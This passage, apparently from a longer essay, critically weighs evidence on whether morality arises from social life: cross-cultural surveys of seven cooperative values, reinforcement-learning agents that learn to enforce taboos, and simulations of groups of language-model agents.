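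Curry and his colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, drawn from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of descriptions by anthropologists and other observers. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and at least one trained observer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and noted whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

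This produced 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property. Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". David Hume thought some moral principles were universal, while John Locke thought nearly every moral principle had been rejected by some society.

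The study found respect for property in 90 per cent of the 60 societies but fair division in only 15 per cent, and the average society showed 4.4 of the seven values. Many of the gaps probably reflect thin records, because the number of values found tended to rise with the number of paragraphs about a society. The study found that no society in the sample condemned any of the seven values, which is a weaker result than finding that all 60 approved of every one.

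The paragraphs describe duties, shame and respect as well as helpful acts, so they concern moral practice, whereas the evidence about ants and bees covered only behaviour. But Paul Bloom, a Yale psychologist who commented on the study, pointed out that it doesn't explain why people see cooperation as a duty and not just as something pleasant, like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of right and wrong, so he concluded that the need to cooperate isn't enough to produce morality. Curry and colleagues replied that some things promote cooperation whether we like it or not, and that other people impose moral demands on us, which would explain why those demands feel objective. This is a reasonable account of why creatures who already make demands on one another would think of them as objective, but it doesn't explain why humans began to make such demands and rats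 did not.

### How much the coding assumed

The figure of 961 out of 962 is so close to perfect that the method may have guaranteed a result like it. Coders were to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as moral approval. If an anthropologist wrote that a village had property rights in its fishing grounds, that would count as evidence that the villagers thought it right to respect those rights.

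Opposite rules can also count as support for the theory, sometimes within the same category. Under reciprocity, the codebook lists both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that honours revenge and one that honours forgiveness both support the theory. Favouring one's family counts under kinship, while dividing the spoils of a joint enterprise without favouritism counts under fairness, so a headman could be acting on one of the seven values whether he gives his nephew the best of the catch or refuses to.

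Curry and colleagues say that in conflicts of this kind, people condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger form, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. They treated the Chuuk thief similarly, as a case in which bold display mattered more than respect for property. This may well be correct, but a theory with seven values and no ranking of them can explain almost any exception by saying that another value won. To test this explanation, researchers would have to say in advance which value should win in which circumstances. Curry and colleagues do predict that societies will give more weight to the kinds of cooperation that matter most in their conditions, but they could tell from the records only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it.

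The commentators also asked about rules that have little to do with cooperation. Bloom mentioned sexual morality, and Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say has led people to starve. The reply was that Hindus may see the cow as a mother, a mark of group identity, a creature that deserves gratitude or a sign of wealth. Each explanation is possible, but being able to offer any of the four after the fact does not mean the theory predicted the taboo. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, objects that the theory neglects disgust, which seems to underlie many rules about purity. The survey could not have settled this because it covered only the seven behaviours.

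The study's results on fairness depended heavily on how fairness was defined. The third reader found it in 148 cases where Curry and Mullins had not, mostly by counting general praise of sharing. Curry and Mullins wanted to count only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and after discussion all three readers agreed on this stricter definition. The looser one would have made fairness look far more common. People who all approve of fairness can also disagree about what is fair. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer.

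A researcher can avoid some of these problems by starting from a society's own rules. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* takes lists of conduct believed to bring divine punishment and derives the moral categories from the texts. The researcher therefore doesn't decide beforehand what morality is about, and can find categories that no theory had included. The method still depends on what scribes chose to write down.

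Despite these limitations, the survey is good evidence that human moral codes vary only within limits. A society that generally despised people who helped their families, or honoured those who betrayed their friends, should have shown up in the 3,460 paragraphs, and none did. The three readers sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval, but one never saw approval where another saw disapproval. The survey is weaker evidence that cooperation is all these codes have in common.

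### Shared descent and contact

The 60 societies are not independent of one another. The archive's sample spreads them across regions to reduce this problem, which Galton raised about Tylor's study of marriage customs, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains. For example, seven of the 11 societies in their Mediterranean group are mostly Muslim, including the Kurds, the Somali and the Hausa. If all seven condemn theft, the rule may have spread among them through religion. Many of the other societies had also traded with Europeans, lived under colonial rule or listened to missionaries before an anthropologist arrived.

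The study found no significant difference between regions in how often the seven values appeared. But it included only nine to eleven societies from each region, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The survey also cannot show whether other intelligent social creatures would develop a moral capacity, because the people in all 60 societies inherited theirs from the same ancestors.

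The survey also has no comparison group, because people in all 60 societies depended on one another. It therefore can't show what happens when they don't. Enke came closer to varying one condition in *Market exposure and human morality*, which compares the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups with more trade between communities and more use of money had stories that put more emphasis on helpful behaviour, trust, moral rules that apply to everyone, and feelings of guilt, shame and anger. To test whether markets were the cause, Enke compared neighbouring societies and used differences in market activity that plausibly arose for reasons unrelated to morals. He calls the causal evidence tentative.

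This fits the thesis that morality emerges from social life, since trade makes people depend on strangers. It also suggests that dependence affects which people a morality covers, as we would expect from Tomasello's account. But folklore is an indirect measure. People may tell many stories about honesty because they value it, or because they keep getting cheated.

Surveys of this kind have more general weaknesses. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that databases of coded ethnography often have systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. The records also depend on whom the anthropologists talked to. For example, a record that people owe respect to their chief may mainly reflect the chief's view rather than one that everyone shared.

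### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading thousands of paragraphs takes so long that the first survey could not go far beyond its sample. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey by using a computer to count how often words associated with each of the seven values appeared in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as being about ethics. These paragraphs covered the original 60 societies and 196 more.

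The researchers drafted the word lists with suggestions from five colleagues who already knew the theory. They then added related words from a large lexical database and removed those that did not fit. The family list includes "clan" and "supermom", and the property list includes "birthright" and "first come first served". They used the earlier study's results to work out how well the word counts predicted a human reader's judgement. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

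| Value | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, computer | 196 other societies, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Heroism | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The computer found six of the seven values in most societies, but it found most of them too often. For heroism, part of the increase comes from counting generosity as well as bravery. Alfano and colleagues report that the computer agreed with the human readers about 80 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the human readers found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared, so a program that never found any would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The computer found family values in 579 paragraphs, and 469 of these were mistakes.

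Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that because the word counts were much the same in the old and new societies, the computer's figures were probably too high by about the same amount in both, so the true figures should also be similar. Their argument is plausible but unproven, and the computer's figures for the new societies are lower for all seven values. Somebody would have to read a sample of the new paragraphs to find out why.

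The method also can't distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. The larger study therefore can't confirm the smaller one's main result, that people approve of these behaviours wherever they mention them. It shows that writers used words associated with the seven values when they described the ethics of many societies. The study isn't an independent test of whether those are the right seven, because the values came from the same theory that guided the choice of words.

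The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves may be the most informative. One observer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. One anthropologist wrote that the Navajo must repay every debt, and another that they recognise no moral obligation to return a favour. Pashtun adults encourage children to steal from other houses and from one another, and people admire a young man's daring theft. Greek shepherds admired a thief who managed to steal their animals, though they still thought the theft was wrong.

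Alfano and colleagues read these cases as conflicts between values, with courage outranking property. This reading fits the shepherds, who felt both admiration and disapproval. It explains the Pashtun children less well, because the adults seem to have been teaching them to steal. The cases suggest that universal approval holds only for values described as broadly as "respect for property", and weakens when we specify whose property and when. They don't refute the idea that living together leads to morality, since the Pashtun plainly have moral standards.

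### Agents that learned to punish

Agents trained from scratch in a simulated world have no human ancestors and have not been trained on text, so they are better suited than human societies to showing where norms come from. The best-known experiment of this kind examined how a group learns to keep and enforce rules, including rules with no obvious purpose. In *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) noted that many human rules, such as what colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anyone's material well-being. Their full study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reported what happened when a group had such a rule.

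In one experiment, artificial agents searched for berries and learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever tended to bring reward. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison acted slowly. An agent had done many other things by the time it took effect, so it had trouble learning which action had caused the harm. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and other agents punished it. Because the punishment came soon after the offence, agents in these groups learned to avoid the berry better than agents in groups without the taboo.

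Surprisingly, groups did better overall when they also had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, even though it meant giving up good food and punishing agents who ate it. Köster and his colleagues attribute this to the extra practice agents got at punishing. If agents broke the useful taboo 10 times in some period and the pointless one 30 times, for example, an agent learning to punish would have 40 occasions to learn from instead of 10. Once agents were good at enforcing rules in general, other agents learned to obey them, including the rule that kept them from being poisoned. The 2020 paper found the benefit in the middle stages of learning, so the pointless rule may be useful mainly while a group is still learning to enforce rules.

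Repeated dealings can sustain even a rule as useless as duelling, and the berry experiment shows one way such a rule could do some good. The experiment also supports the view that social life does not determine the content of a morality. An observer who saw only that the agents punished one another for eating a certain berry could not have told whether the berry was poisonous.

The agents had to learn to recognise an offender, approach it and punish it, but the designers supplied almost everything else. They decided which berries were taboo, marked any agent that ate one so that others could see it had offended, gave the agents a means of punishing, and rewarded them for punishing offenders. The agents therefore learned how to enforce a rule, but they didn't create the rule or discover for themselves that offenders deserve punishment.

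The agents showed third-party enforcement, but they were rewarded for punishing, so prudence fully explains it. The experiment is a good study of how agents learn to live under existing norms, but it was not designed to show that a group without norms would develop them.

A later study by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, left more to the agents, who were not told which acts were wrong. They could see every punishment in the group, learned from these to classify acts as approved or disapproved, and punished accordingly. Shared norms emerged and, under some conditions, helped the group. The content of the norms came from the agents' interactions, as it would in a weakly emergent practice, but the disposition to punish what the group punishes was again part of the design. That disposition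 resembles Darwin's social instincts, in which each member already cares about the opinion of the rest, so the study tests what follows from such a disposition more than where it comes from.

### Groups of language models

Language models, unlike agents trained from scratch, can explain what they are doing and argue about it, and researchers have begun to put them together in groups. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether such a group could settle on a convention without a leader. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 to 200 each chose a name from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent interactions and had no information that it was part of a larger group.

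The groups still agreed on a single name. An agent is likely to reuse a name that has just succeeded, so a name that a few more agents happen to use succeeds more often and spreads further. Groups also favoured some names over others even when individual agents, choosing without any history, showed no preference. Once a group had agreed on a name, a small number of agents that always used a different one could switch the whole group to it.

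The preference for certain names is a clear example of weak emergence. It appeared only when the agents interacted, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed it.

The result was a convention, though, rather than a moral norm. Agents used the group's name because the others did, just as drivers in Britain keep left because everyone else does. When two agents failed to match, the experimenters took points from both, but nobody reproached an agent for choosing the wrong name. Unlike the fishing families, the agents could not gain by departing from what everybody else did. The experiment shows how agreement can form and change, which is part of how norms spread, but not how agents come to keep a rule that requires them to give something up.

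### Assigned moralities in a simulated wilderness

Sacrifices and temptations play a much larger part in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a study by Zhou, Tang and colleagues accepted for a 2026 conference on computational linguistics. They asked when a moral disposition helps an individual survive. Each agent is run by a language model and lives as a hunter-gatherer in a world described in text. Agents can gather plants safely, hunt dangerous animals alone or together, share food, talk, have children, rob and fight. They die when they run out of health or reach old age.

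Every agent starts with the aim of surviving and reproducing, and with one of four moral types:

- Universal agents care about everyone.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Kin-focused agents care about their relatives and use everyone else.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves, though they do have children.

Each run began with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type. Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary setting eight times and each of three variations four times. Each variation changed one thing: it made food scarcer, allowed one round of talking and sharing before each action instead of two, or kept agents from seeing one another's types. For each type, the table shows the number of runs in which at least one member was still alive after 80 steps.

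| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. In the ordinary setting, kin-focused agents did best because they accepted help from universal agents and used what they gained for their own children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared with each other and excluded agents that gave nothing back. Selfish agents sometimes killed one another, reasoning that another selfish agent was only a competitor.

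Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the difficulty of judging others. They argue that when it is hard to tell who can be trusted, a reciprocal agent may turn away a good partner by mistake, while a universal agent helps everybody and soon gets a reputation for it. The setting with hidden types supports this, because universal agents survived in every run. They also cite the setting with less communication, but there reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in only two. Selfish agents were not clearly the worst off in every setting, since in the ordinary one they survived as often as reciprocal agents.

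Four runs are weak evidence, since a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four about one time in sixteen. Each type also began with only two members, so a single failed hunt could badly hurt its chances. The evidence from the ordinary setting is stronger, because Zhou and colleagues repeated it eight times with each of two other language models, and kin-focused agents again survived most often.

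The larger problem is that the agents were assigned their moralities and did not develop them. Zhou and colleagues say that individual agents behave as instructed and that only how each type fares in the population is emergent. The program also has each agent check that its plans fit its assigned type, so a selfish agent that began to wonder whether it ought to share would have been steered back to selfishness. This check makes the experiment a cleaner test of selection, but it prevents agents from reasoning their way to a different morality. The study is therefore closer to Danielson's tournament of moral robots than to a test of whether morality emerges from reasoning, although its agents can talk, remember and misjudge one another.

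### What human text makes it impossible to show

The agents in *Why Are We Moral?* can draw morality from the human writing their language model learned from, as well as from their instructions. When selfish agents kill one another, they may only be behaving as selfish characters do in stories. Even if a group of such agents developed a complete moral practice, with guilt, reproach and punishment, morality would not have arisen a second time.

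The agreement between the three models that Zhou and colleagues compared is weak evidence, because all three had learned from human writing. Rewording the instructions is a better check. When Zhou and colleagues did this, another model could still identify an agent's assigned type from its behaviour nearly as often as before. This shows that the agents followed their roles under different wordings, but not that the same types would have survived, which is the result that matters here.

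We can still learn a good deal from language models about how norms spread and last among agents that already have the concepts. An experimenter can hide reputations, limit conversation or plant a stubborn minority and then run the same society again, which nobody can do with the Navajo or the Greeks. The naming game is particularly useful because human writing contains no moral reason to prefer one arbitrary name to another. The more a rule resembles a familiar human one, the harder it is to tell whether the agents arrived at it through their dealings with each other or recognised it. A world where shared food spoils and makes people ill would be a useful test, because agents that had merely recognised the rule about sharing would probably go on praising those who share.

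### Comparing the evidence

The next table sets the three bodies of evidence against the requirements for a test.

| Evidence | Independent origin | A mark of morality beyond cooperation | One condition varied at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human societies | None for the moral capacity; uncertain for moral codes | Yes: duty, shame and blame | Hardly; Enke's comparison of markets comes closest |
| Agents trained from scratch | No human examples, but designers supplied the taboos or the wish to punish | Third-party punishment, for a reward | Yes: a useful rule, then a pointless one |
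| Groups of language models | None | None in the naming game; assigned in the wilderness | Yes: food, communication and visibility |

Combining the rows does not produce a complete test. Humans have moral practices, but we can't remove their need for one another and start again. The berry-eating agents had no human past, but they punished because punishing earned them reward. The agents' lack of a human past and humans' guilt and reproach can't be combined to show that agents without a human past develop guilt and reproach.

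There is also almost no evidence about how the strong treat the weak, although such evidence would best distinguish the thesis that morality comes from reasoning from the thesis that it comes from social life. The closest evidence in the human surveys is approval of deference, which the human readers found in 58 per cent of the 60 societies. This shows that many moral codes include respect for superiors, but not whether superiors refrain from harming people who could never resist them, or whether they would still refrain if unobserved.

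A modified berry experiment could test whether agents start enforcing rules because they need one another. The designers would remove the reward for punishing, leave offenders unmarked, and compare groups whose members need partners with groups whose members don't. Agents that learned only to guard their own food would be retaliating, as the chimpanzees did, without enforcing a rule.
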